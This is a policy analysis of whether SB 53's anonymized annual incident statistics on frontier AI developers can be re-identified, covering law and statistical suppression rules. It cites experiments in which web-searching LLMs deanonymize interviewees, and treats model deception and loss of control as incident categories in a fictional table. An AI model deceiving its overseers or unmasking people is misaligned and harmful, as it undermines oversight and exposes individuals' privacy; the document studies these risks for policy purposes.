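Linkage used to require a person with time and patience. Three experiments from 2026 show that language models with web search can do much of it when the target is an individual.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts of interviews it had conducted about people's use of AI, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li selected 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned specific research projects, then used language models to search for matching publications and identified 6 of the 24 scientists.

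Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a similar test on 33 of the scientists. Their system named 11, and 9 of those matches appeared correct when the researchers checked them by hand. For a more reliable measure, they also tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. It correctly identified 226 users, or 67%, and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers caution that these users were probably easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles may not care much about anonymity.

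*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew each person's identity. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, blocking search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The five best combinations identified the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Even without web search, three of the models identified the right person in between 15% and 28% of interviews, using what they had learned in training.

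For six of the combinations that used web search, between 89% and 97% of the names that a model gave with high confidence were correct, compared with between 18% and 45% of all the names it gave. An attacker could therefore use the models' confidence to discard doubtful guesses without having to check them all.

Removing names did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that the models had identified. At least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

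These rates depend heavily on which texts the researchers chose. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Li's 25% success rate was for scientists who had described particular projects, and most of the other interviews probably contained fewer useful clues.

None of these experiments tested companies. An incident summary is harder to identify than an interview in some ways and easier in others. It is harder because it contains far less information, with perhaps 15 words in a one-line description compared with about 800 words of answers in each artificial interview. Cal OES could also write the description itself, which would remove any clues in the developer's writing style.

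Identification is easier with far fewer candidates. Lermen and colleagues note that with only two candidates, random guessing is right about half the time, while finding one person among 10,000 requires a much stronger attacker. In Wen and Li's test, much of the difficulty was finding the person. Once the right person appeared in a search result, the models identified them more than 88% of the time. An attacker trying to identify one of five developers doesn't need that search, because all the candidates are already known.

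This also means the success rates don't carry over directly. A score of 48% is impressive when the answer could be almost anyone with a public profile, but in the one-incident year, a program that always answered "A" would be right 50% of the time.

Language models would probably add little re-identification risk to an entry like the hypothetical one for Hugging Face, because any reporter on the subject could identify the company in minutes. They could add more risk to a vague entry by searching years of technical reports, court filings and employees' posts for an event that fits. The results for masked names suggest that deleting the company's name from a description would do little to prevent this. The experiments apply more directly to the Attorney General's report on disclosures by covered employees, because those disclosures come from individual people.

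### What New York, Illinois and the EU will publish

Governments other than California's will also have information about these incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and both define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does. The EU's AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
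| Who receives reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | The AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| First anonymized annual report | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | None required |
| Official public list | None | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Models with systemic risk |

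Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws use the phrase "anonymized and aggregated information" without defining it. They also adopt SB 53's public records exemption and its limits on what the annual report may contain. Both states tell their agencies to include other information the agencies consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. New York's office may also consider further publication requirements, including for information produced after an incident. Both states could therefore publish more than counts, and any additional detail could help a reader identify an entry in California's report.

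New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements, and each state must publish a list of those that have done so. These lists will also help readers, by replacing much of the guesswork about how many companies the laws cover. They will be incomplete, though, because they will leave out smaller frontier developers, which still have to report incidents.

Audit reports required by Illinois could also help readers identify developers in anonymized statistics. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If an audit report described a failed response to an incident at a named developer, readers could look for a matching entry in the states' anonymized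 reports.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the states' threshold. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Article 78 requires the authorities to keep the information confidential. But Article 78(5) lets them share it with governments outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, as Arnold and Llerena note.

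Although these rules require confidentiality, the public knows that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, and that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. If California had counted the breach in an anonymized table, news of the European investigation would have helped readers link it to OpenAI. A regulator that takes action against a company usually has to name it, so enforcement in one jurisdiction can help readers identify a company in another jurisdiction's anonymized statistics.

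The US government may become another source. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that created channels for reporting incidents and near-misses. If the federal government publishes counts, readers can compare those with the states' figures too.

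### Subtracting one state's count from another's

Pooling different governments' figures would not do much to hide the largest developers. Larger totals are usually safer to publish, but the three states cover nearly the same companies, so combining their reports would mostly count the same incidents three times. Adding the EU's figures would bring in some smaller developers and more kinds of incident, but the largest developers would probably still account for most of the total.

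Two governments' totals can also reveal a developer's count when neither total would do so alone. Suppose California reports the nine incidents at A, B, C, D and E. Another state covers A, B, D and E but not C, and reports eight incidents for the same events and period. A reader can subtract eight from nine and conclude that C had exactly one, even though neither report names C.

The same subtraction works for whichever developer the other state leaves out:

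| Developer not covered by the other state | Other state's total | What subtraction reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | A had six incidents |
| B | 7 | B had two incidents |
| C | 8 | C had one incident |
| D | 9 | D had no incidents |

Identical totals can therefore reveal as much as different totals. If both states also split their totals by type, the reader learns what kind of incident C had. California would report seven deception incidents and two involving loss of control, while the other state would report seven deception incidents and only one involving loss of control, so C's incident must have involved loss of control.

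New York's law applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so its coverage could differ from California's. The largest developers offer their models in both states, so New York will probably cover all of these developers, and differences between the states' incident totals are more likely to come from particular models. For example, an incident involving an unreleased model that a company runs only on computers in California could count there but not in New York. Anyone comparing the totals could then tell that one incident involved a model with no presence in New York, which suggests internal use even if neither state published that detail.

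Federal reporting could also make the two states' totals differ. Unlike California, New York requires developers that follow an equivalent federal standard to send it copies of their federal reports. If both states approved the same standard and only one developer chose to follow it, New York's total would include that developer's incidents and California's might not. The difference between the totals could reveal how many incidents that developer had.

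Readers won't be able to compare two states' figures until January 2028, when California's second report and New York's first should both cover incidents reviewed during 2027. Illinois's first report, a year later, may cover two years because it has no earlier report to start from. Readers could still compare it with the combined figures from two of California's annual reports.

Small differences in timing could make the subtraction misleading. Suppose A discovers an incident on December 20. A must report it to New York within about three days but has until January 4 to tell California. If California therefore counts the incident in the following year's report, its total for this year falls from nine to eight. A reader who subtracts New York's eight will conclude that C had no incidents, when it had one. Adding separate random noise to each state's total would also make the difference less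 accurate, although repeated noisy releases about the same incidents gradually weaken that protection. If the states agreed on common reporting periods and counting rules, the public could compare their figures more easily, but subtraction would also become more reliable.

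## What does "anonymized and aggregated" require in law?

How far Cal OES must go to prevent such inferences depends on what "anonymized and aggregated" means in section 22757.13(g) of SB 53. The California Legislature defined 12 terms in the act, including "deploy" and "property", but not "anonymized" or "aggregated".

"Aggregated" is easier to interpret than "anonymized". Aggregating incidents means combining them into totals, so a list with one line per incident would probably not qualify, even without names. A year with only one incident is less clear, because a count of one describes a single event. But SB 53 requires a report every year, with no exception for years with few incidents, so a count of one is presumably acceptable.

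"Anonymized" is harder to interpret, partly because SB 53 does not specify whose identity Cal OES must hide. It could be the developer's identity, or only the identity of a person who reported an incident.

### Is a developer's name itself off limits?

The duty to anonymize is separate from the ban on information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, so Cal OES could comply with one and violate the other. For example, describing an unfixed flaw that let thieves reach a model's weights could endanger cybersecurity even if Cal OES named no one. If Cal OES wrote that D had no incidents in the fictional year, it would reveal no trade secret, but the information would not be anonymous.

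The bar probably does not cover a developer's name alone. California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A developer could argue that the fact of an incident qualifies, since rivals could use it to win customers. This argument seems weak because the fact would embarrass the developer without teaching rivals anything about its technology. Naming a developer could compromise cybersecurity if attackers learned from it which company had an unfixed weakness, but that would depend on the incident and the timing.

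Another part of SB 53 supports this reading. It requires developers to publish certain safety documents under their own names, but lets them redact the documents to protect the same four interests. Because the developer is already named in this setting, the Legislature's use of the same list suggests that it did not regard identity as one of those interests. If so, a developer's anonymity depends almost entirely on the word "anonymized".

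### No name, or no reasonable inference?

That word has two plausible meanings. Under the narrow one, Cal OES complies if the report names no developer. Under the broad one, it complies only if no reader could reasonably infer a developer's name.

The narrow reading fits ordinary usage, since an anonymous letter is still anonymous if the recipient guesses who wrote it. It also fits the rules for the Attorney General's report, which require anonymity but also protect covered employees' confidentiality in a separate clause. The Legislature would have had little need for that clause if "anonymized" already ruled out every reasonable inference. The state constitution also favors the narrow reading, because it requires courts to interpret a law narrowly if it limits the public's right of access. The California Court of Appeal quoted this rule in *Sander v. State Bar of California* (2018).

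However, the narrow reading would let Cal OES attribute an incident to "the maker of ChatGPT", which identifies the developer without naming it. It would also weaken the exemption of filings from public records requests, because readers could learn much of the withheld information from the annual report.

### What the committee expected

The reporting clause was not in the original bill. In April 2025, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By early July it required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General but did not yet require an annual report.

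In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for public summaries to SB 53. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, committee staff explained that only the Attorney General would otherwise see the filings, so other decision-makers could overlook significant risks. They wrote that the summaries would not reveal trade secrets, the identities of the people reporting, or "which large developer the report concerns". The committee repeated this assurance almost word for word in September, after lawmakers had moved incident reporting to Cal OES.

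This is the best evidence for the broad reading because it shows that the committee expected anonymity to cover developers as well as individuals, and a table that lets readers work out who filed reveals which developer a filing concerns. California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous. But the Legislature did not enact the analysis, and the September version was partly out of date. It described Cal OES as summarizing whistleblower reports, a task the bill by then gave to the Attorney General, so staff may have copied the July passage without reconsidering it.

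The July bill would also have made the assurance easier to keep, because it made more events reportable. Developers would have had to report theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, and deception by a model even if it didn't increase catastrophic risk. The committee's amendments would have required a report the first time a model crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds. These rules would probably have produced more filings from more developers. Lawmakers later narrowed the definition of an incident but kept the words "anonymized and aggregated".

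### Why privacy definitions fit companies badly

The California Consumer Privacy Act has the kind of definitions that SB 53 lacks. It treats information as "deidentified" only if it "cannot reasonably be used to infer information about" a particular consumer or otherwise be linked to one. "Aggregate consumer information" must describe a group and must not be reasonably linkable to any consumer or household. Deidentifying individual records does not make them aggregate information, which supports the view that a list of incidents is not aggregated.

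Supporters of the broad reading can argue that these definitions show what such words usually mean in California law. Supporters of the narrow reading can reply that California's lawmakers know how to write a test based on inference and did not write one here.

The definitions do not bind Cal OES, because they protect consumers, meaning California residents, and regulate businesses that hold data about them. They would also be hard to apply, because a business that relies on the "deidentified" definition must require recipients by contract not to re-identify anyone, and Cal OES cannot sign a contract with every visitor to its website.

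The more serious problem is that these definitions work best for large groups. A company can publish many statistics about a million customers without letting readers infer anything about any one of them, but almost any statistic about five developers lets readers infer something about each. A strict ban on such inferences would rule out publishing the zeros and the total of nine in the fictional year, and perhaps every useful number. The Legislature can hardly have intended so strict a ban, since it required a report every year.

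The most workable reading, between these extremes, is that Cal OES may publish totals that reveal something about all developers but must not let readers reasonably link a particular incident to a particular developer. This fits the committee's assurance about "which" developer a filing concerns. It would allow the total of nine and the zeros, but it would forbid a phrase like "the maker of ChatGPT" or a description that readers could easily match to the news.

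In the one-incident year, an outsider would put the chance that A filed at 50%, and it would remain unclear whether that is a reasonable inference. SB 53 does not specify whether the statistics must prevent identification by the public or by a rival that can subtract its own filings. It also does not expressly authorize Cal OES to settle these questions by regulation, since the only rulemaking power in the reporting section concerns federal standards.

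### The bar exam case

*Sander v. Superior Court* shows how California courts have handled a request for anonymized data. Law professor Richard Sander and the First Amendment Coalition wanted the State Bar's records on everyone who took the bar exam from 1972 to 2008, including their race, law school, grades, admission test scores and exam results. They hoped to help researchers study whether preferential admissions were related to racial gaps in pass rates.

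In 2013, the state Supreme Court ruled that the Bar had to provide the data if it could do so in a form that protected applicants' privacy and if no other interest outweighed the public's. It sent the case back for a trial on those questions, where Sander's side proposed four ways to protect applicants:

| Protocol | Main protections |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers use the data in a supervised room and agree not to re-identify anyone; the Bar first removes about 30% of records |
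| 2 | The Bar merges races and graduation years into broader groups, so that at least 11 records match on school, year, race and whether the person ever passed |
| 3 | The Bar replaces scores with relative positions, and most school names with "California" or "out of state" |
| 4 | As in Protocol 2, but the Bar also deletes the school from a random 25% of records and rounds or removes grades |

Latanya Sweeney, who devised k-anonymity, testified for the Bar that every protocol left some applicants identifiable. Protocols 2 and 4 applied k-anonymity to only four variables, and she showed that outsiders might know other variables, such as test scores and grades. Luk Arbuckle, an expert for Sander, replied that this information was not publicly available and that groups of 11 gave enough protection. Sander's experts did not recommend Protocol 3 because it made the data much less useful. According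 to the Equal Justice Society's *Court of Appeal Upholds State Bar's Decision to Protect Bar Applicant Privacy* (2018), Sweeney also said that her undergraduates had re-identified similar data on minority law students that Sander had posted online.

Sweeney's testimony covered "group re-identification", in which a few records match a small number of people. If a release shows that six of seven named people have a genetic disposition toward cancer, each of the seven appears likely to have it, even though nobody knows which one does not. Incident statistics could have a similar effect. If Cal OES disclosed that three of the five fictional developers had filed incident reports, a reader who knew nothing else would estimate a 60% chance that any given developer had filed one.

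The trial judge ruled for the Bar on five grounds, including that applicants could be identified under any of the protocols. The California Court of Appeal upheld the decision but considered only one ground, which was unrelated to re-identification. Under the Public Records Act, an agency may have to search, extract, compile or redact existing data but does not have to create new records. The court held that merging categories and replacing scores with new values would create new records. In a letter, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and 13 media organizations urged the state Supreme Court to review this ruling, arguing that it would limit public access to large government databases (*Sander v. State Bar of California*, 2018).

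*Sander* therefore does not settle what "anonymized" means or how much re-identification risk is acceptable. Cal OES also cannot rely on the case to avoid aggregating incidents, because SB 53 requires the agency to create a new report.

The ruling does make it harder for outsiders to demand more detail. If Cal OES published only the total of nine, a journalist could not use the Public Records Act to make it produce a new table. Asking for ranges would not help. The court relied on a federal case in which the Center for Public Integrity had asked a regulator to replace companies' figures with ranges, or to show only whether each figure was above zero. The judge held that either change would create new records.

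An internal spreadsheet that already counted incidents by type would be an existing record, and SB 53's exemption refers to the reports submitted to Cal OES, not to the office's own tallies. Cal OES could still try to withhold the spreadsheet under another exemption, such as the general one for cases where the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

### Who can see the full filings?

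The anonymity rule applies to the annual report but not to the filings it is based on. The Legislature justified exempting those filings from the Public Records Act by finding that they might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and it did not mention developers' reputations.

An exemption from the Public Records Act generally lets an agency withhold a record but does not forbid the agency from releasing it. SB 53 is stricter about "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", which only staff with a specific need to know may see. That rule appears in a passage about developers' risk assessments, but its wording may be broad enough to cover incident filings marked as involving internal use.

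SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass complete filings to the Legislature, federal agencies or other officials. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to the same four interests that the annual report must not compromise. This rule is weaker than the one for the annual report, because they may send a filing despite such risks.

SB 53 does not require the recipients to keep filings confidential. Its exemption applies only to the Public Records Act, while other laws govern requests for records held by the Legislature and federal agencies. Those laws have their own exemptions, which may not protect a filing as well.

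Officials can also identify a developer in public testimony, as Jonathan Snow of Cal OES did when he discussed OpenAI's incident at the August 2026 hearing. The requirement to anonymize the annual report did not apply to his remarks.

### Must the annual report be public?

SB 53 requires Cal OES to "transmit" the report to the Legislature and the Governor. It does not mention publication, but it requires Cal OES to follow California *Government Code section 9795*, which requires state agencies to post such reports on their websites. Cal OES must also send every legislator a summary of no more than one page, and the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal office, must include the report in a public list.

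Section 9795 makes no exception for confidential material, so Cal OES cannot use the report to give legislators details that it withholds from the public. If it wants legislators to know which developer had an incident, it can send them the filing under a separate power.

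## Which rules do statistical agencies use when few companies stand behind a number?

SB 53 gives Cal OES no numerical test for deciding when a count is anonymous. Statistical agencies have used such tests for decades, because a figure such as a region's mining revenue may come from only two or three companies. Under each test, the agency looks at who contributed to a table cell and either publishes the number or leaves it blank, which statisticians call suppression. The tests don't bind Cal OES, but they are the obvious model for it.

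US agencies have long relied on *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a federal handbook from 1994 that underwent a major revision in 2005. The Subcommittee on Updating Statistical Methods for Safeguarding Protected Data has since revised it again and renamed it the Data Protection Toolkit. The working paper describes a 2002 law that forbids federal agencies from releasing confidential statistical data in "identifiable form". That phrase covers anything from which a reader could reasonably infer a respondent's identity, directly or indirectly, so it resembles the broad reading of "anonymized" in SB 53. In practice, agencies decide most cases by arithmetic rather than by debating what is reasonable for each number.

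The arithmetic uses the amount each company contributes, such as its sales. For incident reports, that amount is the number of incidents, so A contributes 6, B 2 and C 1 to the fictional year's total of 9.

### A minimum number of contributors

The simplest rule is to withhold a table cell if fewer than *n* companies contribute to it. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a European handbook chapter on tables of amounts, gives 3 as the usual choice for *n*. With one contributor, the published number is that company's own figure. With two, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. With three, a company that subtracts its own figure gets only the sum of the other two.

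The total of 9 passes because A, B and C all contribute to it. The two non-zero counts by incident type both fail because each comes from only two companies. A and B had deception incidents (5 and 2), and A and C had loss-of-control incidents (1 each), so Cal OES would withhold both counts.

The problem is worse in more detailed tables. In the earlier breakdown by type, quarter and internal use, no cell had more than two incidents, so none could have three contributors, and Cal OES would have to withhold all seven non-empty cells.

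Since 2017, the Census Bureau's *County Business Patterns* has included a cell only if it covers at least three establishments. An establishment is a single site, so one company could own all three. SDCTools recommends combining everything that belongs to one company before applying any rule. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) likewise applies the minimum to whole groups of companies under common ownership. For Cal OES, this means counting each developer once, even if it makes several filings or two of its subsidiaries file separately.

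Three contributors are not enough if two of them share their figures. B and C could subtract their combined three incidents from the total of nine and learn that A had six. To protect against this, an agency needs a minimum of four contributors, and this total would not meet it.

However, SDCTools argues that a minimum above three contributors seldom makes sense, because an agency can't tell how many contributors' figures an intruder already has. In its example, a cell has 100 companies, 99 of which are on the stock market and must publish their figures. Anyone could find the last company's figure by subtracting the other 99 from the cell's total, but it would be absurd to withhold every cell with fewer than 101 contributors. Cal OES would have the same problem if developers announced their own incidents, since it could not know in advance which developers would.

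### When one or two companies dominate

A cell can have many contributors and still reveal one company's figure. SDCTools gives a hypothetical example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the revenue. The regional total meets any reasonable minimum number of contributors, but it is a very good estimate of the largest company's revenue.

The (*n*,*k*) dominance rule deals with this. An agency withholds a cell if the *n* largest contributors account for more than *k* percent of it:

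*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *T*

*T* is the cell's total, *x*₁ is the largest contribution, *x*₂ the second largest, and so on. The Census Bureau formerly used a rule of this kind for its economic census and kept the values of *n* and *k* secret.

In the example, A has 66.7% of the incidents, and A and B together have 88.9%, so the total fails a (2,85) rule. The Government Analysis Function lists (1,60), (1,75) and (2,90) as typical values. The total would fail the (1,60) rule and pass the other two.

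A dominance rule that checks only the largest contributor can pass a cell even when the second-largest can closely estimate the largest's value. SDCTools gives the example of a cell totaling 100,000, with a largest contribution of 50,000 and a second-largest of 49,000. The cell passes a (1,90) rule, which flags a cell only when one company contributes more than 90% of the total. But the second-largest company can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure.

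The deception count has the same problem. A had five of the seven incidents, or 71.4%, so a (1,75) rule would allow Cal OES to publish the total, even though B's upper limit for A would then equal A's actual count.

### How closely a rival can estimate the largest company

The *p*-percent rule starts from what a competitor could work out. An agency withholds a cell if the total minus the two largest contributions is less than *p* percent of the largest:

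*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

The left side is the error that the second-largest contributor makes when it estimates the largest contributor's value. B subtracts its own 2 incidents from the total of 9 and concludes that A had at most 7. A had 6, so the estimate is too high by 1, because B could not subtract C's incident, which is all that remains of the total after removing A's and B's.

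B can estimate A's count more closely than anyone else. C would subtract its own incident and get 8, while an outsider, with nothing to subtract, would get 9. *Methods for Tabular Data*, the working paper's chapter on tables, explains that if the largest contributor is safe from the second-largest, every smaller contributor is safe too. An agency therefore needs to check only that pair.

The remainder is 1. With *p* set at 15, it must be at least 0.9 (15% of 6), so Cal OES could publish the total. With *p* at 20, it must be at least 1.2, so Cal OES would have to withhold the total. The dividing line is 16.7%, or one-sixth. According to the Government Analysis Function, agencies typically choose values between 5% and 25%, so two agencies following the same guidance could make opposite decisions about this total.

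SDCTools prefers the *p*-percent rule to a dominance rule for two companies because the dominance rule tends to withhold too much. The two rules roughly correspond when *k* = 10,000/(100 + *p*), so *p* = 15 corresponds to *k* = 87. A and B together have 88.9% of the incidents, so the dominance rule would withhold the total. But B's estimate of A is off by 16.7%, which is more than the 15% minimum error the agency wanted, so the *p*-percent rule would allow the total to be published.

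The example gives these results:

| Rule | Total: 9 (A 6, B 2, C 1) | Deception: 7 (A 5, B 2) | Loss of control: 2 (A 1, C 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| (1,60) dominance | Withhold | Withhold | Publish |
| (1,75) dominance | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| (2,85) dominance | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| (2,90) dominance | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
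| *p* = 15 | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| *p* = 20 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

Under the *p*-percent rule, an agency always withholds a non-empty cell with fewer than three contributors, because nothing remains after it subtracts the two largest contributions. An agency can make the rule stricter by assuming that several contributors will share their figures with each other. If B and C do this, nothing remains after subtracting the contributions of A, B and C from the total of 9, so the total fails for every value of *p*.

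Another extension, the *pq* rule, accounts for what competitors know before publication. Under the ordinary *p*-percent rule, agencies assume that competitors can estimate one another's contributions only to within 100%, that is, between zero and twice the true figure. If competitors can estimate them to within a smaller margin, *q* percent, the agency replaces *p* with 100 × *p*/*q*. For example, if B can estimate the smaller developers' incidents to within 50%, a rule with *p* = 10 becomes as strict as one with *p* = 20, and the total fails.

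The *pq* rule doesn't work well for such small whole numbers, though. C had one incident, so an estimate within 50% must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the only whole number in that range is 1. B could therefore work out that C had one incident and A had six (9 − 2 − 1). Yet the total would pass with *p* = 5 and *q* = 50, because the rule requires a remainder of only 0.6 and the actual remainder is 1. The rule suits quantities like revenue, where a 50% error leaves many possible values.

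### One formula for all these rules

Cox showed in 1981 that the dominance and *p*-percent rules belong to one family, according to *Methods for Tabular Data*. In each case, the agency ranks the contributions from largest to smallest, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the sum is above zero, the cell is sensitive. Cox called this a linear sensitivity measure. For the *p*-percent rule, the measure is:

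*S* = *x*₁ − (100/*p*) × (*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The largest contribution has a weight of 1, the second largest 0, and each of the others −100/*p*. For the total of 9, *S* is 6 − 6.67 = −0.67 at *p* = 15, so the total is safe, and 6 − 5 = 1 at *p* = 20, so the total is sensitive.

Cox also proved that if the weights never increase from larger contributors to smaller ones, combining two safe cells always produces another safe cell. Because of this property, called subadditivity, an agency that has found every county's figure safe doesn't need to test the state total.

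The sum of two unsafe cells can be safe or unsafe. The deception and loss-of-control counts are both unsafe at *p* = 15, but their sum is safe because B can't accurately estimate A's number without knowing C's, and C can't do so without knowing B's. When the sum is safe, an agency can protect one withheld number by withholding the other.

### Blank cells that protect other blank cells

Withholding a number doesn't protect it if readers can calculate it from the others. SDCTools gives the example of an industry whose three branches produced €56,600 million in total. If an agency publishes that total and the figures for two branches, €47,600 million and €8,002 million, anyone can subtract the two figures from the total and find that the third branch produced €998 million.

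The agency therefore has to withhold at least one more number, even if that number is harmless by itself. Statisticians call the first withheld number a primary suppression and the additional one a complementary suppression. The Government Analysis Function warns that one unsafe cell in a business table can require up to three complementary suppressions.

In the example, both non-empty types fail the minimum of three contributors, so both are withheld and readers cannot work out either count by subtraction. If three developers had contributed to the deception count, only the loss-of-control count would be unsafe. Cal OES would still have to withhold both, because readers could otherwise subtract the deception count of 7 from the total of 9. It could not withhold one of the two empty types instead of the deception count. *Methods for Tabular Data* explains that a zero cannot protect another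 number, because adding zero to an unsafe cell leaves it unchanged.

With only two non-empty types, then, Cal OES cannot withhold one without withholding the other unless it also withholds the total. It would publish a total of 9, two zeros and two blanks:

| Deceptive behavior | Loss of control | Access to weights | Catastrophic harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Withheld | 0 | 0 | 9 |

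Readers can still narrow down the two withheld numbers, which must add up to 9. If readers know that Cal OES withholds only non-zero numbers, each must be between 1 and 8. If Cal OES sometimes withholds zeros too, each could be from 0 to 9.

In larger tables, each blank belongs to both a row and a column, so readers can use both totals to narrow its possible values further. SDCTools gives an example with four blanks in two rows and two columns. The missing numbers add up to 7 and 3 in the rows, and to 6 and 4 in the columns. The top-left number cannot exceed 6, the sum of the missing numbers in its column. The number below it cannot exceed 3, the sum for its row, so the top-left number must be at least 6 minus 3, or 3. For bigger tables, both agencies and intruders can find these limits with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that satisfies a set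 of equations.

The agency then has to check that the limits aren't too narrow. Under the *p*-percent rule, the highest possible value of a blank must exceed the true value by at least:

(*p*/100) × *x*₁ − (*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

A and B account for the whole deception count, and A's five incidents are the largest contribution. At *p* = 20, the required margin is 1 (20% of 5). The highest possible value is 8, one more than the true 7, so the blank just passes. At *p* = 25, the required margin would be 1.25 and the blank would fail.

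But SDCTools cautions that a blank can pass this check and still be unsafe. This tends to happen when the only other blank in the row is also sensitive, or when one company contributes to both. Both conditions apply here, since A had incidents of both types. The agency must also test the two blanks as a single cell, which here is the published total of 9. At *p* = 20, that total is unsafe because B can use it to estimate A's incidents to within 16.7%.

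The table's usefulness therefore depends on whether the total is safe to publish. At *p* = 15, Cal OES could publish the total of 9 and the two zeros. At *p* = 20, it would have to withhold the total as well, and the public would learn only that no incident involved access to weights or catastrophic harm.

Choosing blanks is much harder for a national economic survey, which may have tens of thousands of connected cells. In 2000, Fischetti and Salazar formulated this as the optimization problem of finding the set of blanks that protects every sensitive cell and loses the least information. *A Unified Mathematical Programming Framework for different Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* (Salazar-González, 2002) describes an integer linear programming model that determines whether to publish or withhold each cell.

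The best solution depends on how the agency measures lost information. According to SDCTools, minimizing only the number of blanks tends to remove many of the largest figures, so agencies usually give important cells more weight. These methods matter for the federal government, especially now. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred two of its statistical agencies from using random noise in June 2026. The methods wouldn't help Cal OES much, because a person can check every possible set of blanks in a table with four types and a total, and no algorithm can find a harmless number to withhold if the table doesn't contain one.

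### Why thresholds for data on people don't work here

Agencies that publish data about people often use a larger minimum. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, does not allow tables based on its data to show counts from 1 to 10. The de-identification guidelines of California's Health and Human Services Agency also restrict small counts and take into account the size of the population behind each count.

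The protection that a minimum count gives depends heavily on the size of the population. If a table shows that 11 of a county's 60,000 residents have a rare disease, a neighbor who knows nothing else has little reason to suspect any particular person. For tables from household surveys, the Government Analysis Function suggests that areas should generally have at least 50,000 people. California, by comparison, has only about four to twelve developers.

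A minimum of 11 would be both too strict and too lenient for incident counts. Cal OES would have to withhold the total of 9, along with any other total from 1 to 10, which probably covers most years. If it still published zeros, a blank would reveal that at least one incident had occurred. But it could publish a total of 12 even if every incident were A's. Like k-anonymity, the Medicare rule works best when each person counts only once.

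Cal OES could instead apply the threshold to developers, counting each one only once. In the fictional year, three developers filed and two did not. Both counts are below 11, as they would be in any year with only five developers.

Lowering the threshold, even to three, doesn't solve this. If five developers are split into those that filed and those that didn't, the smaller group has at most two members, so the number would fail the rule in any year when some filed and others didn't. It would pass only if all five filed or none did, and publishing it would then reveal what every developer had done.

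A rule requiring at least two companies in each group would sometimes allow publication, as it does when three companies filed and two did not. But D, which did not file, would learn that exactly one of the other four also did not. With no other information, D would estimate a 75% chance that each of those four had filed, compared with an outsider's 60%.

### Hiding amounts and hiding participation

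The rules for business statistics protect the size of a company's contribution, and usually assume that everyone already knows which companies contributed. In SDCTools' examples, a mining company knows that it has exactly one competitor in the next region and wants to learn how much that competitor earns. *Methods for Tabular Data* makes the same assumption when it explains that so much information about businesses is already public that agencies generally don't treat counts of businesses as sensitive. The Census Bureau has described these counts as harmless enough to publish in all its tables, even where it withheld the businesses' sales.

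With safety incidents, the most damaging fact may be that a developer filed any reports at all. If a rival can work out only that a company's revenue is between $40 million and $80 million, the real figure stays confidential. A range of four to eight incidents is equally wide in proportion, but it still reveals that the developer filed reports, which may be what it most wanted to keep secret.

D and E filed nothing, so they add zero to every cell and never change a result under the dominance or *p*-percent rule. Both rules also allow an agency to publish a cell with no incidents, because zero is neither more than *k* percent nor less than *p* percent of zero. But zeros can be revealing, and according to sdctools' chapter on frequency tables, an agency using suppression would have to blank those too.

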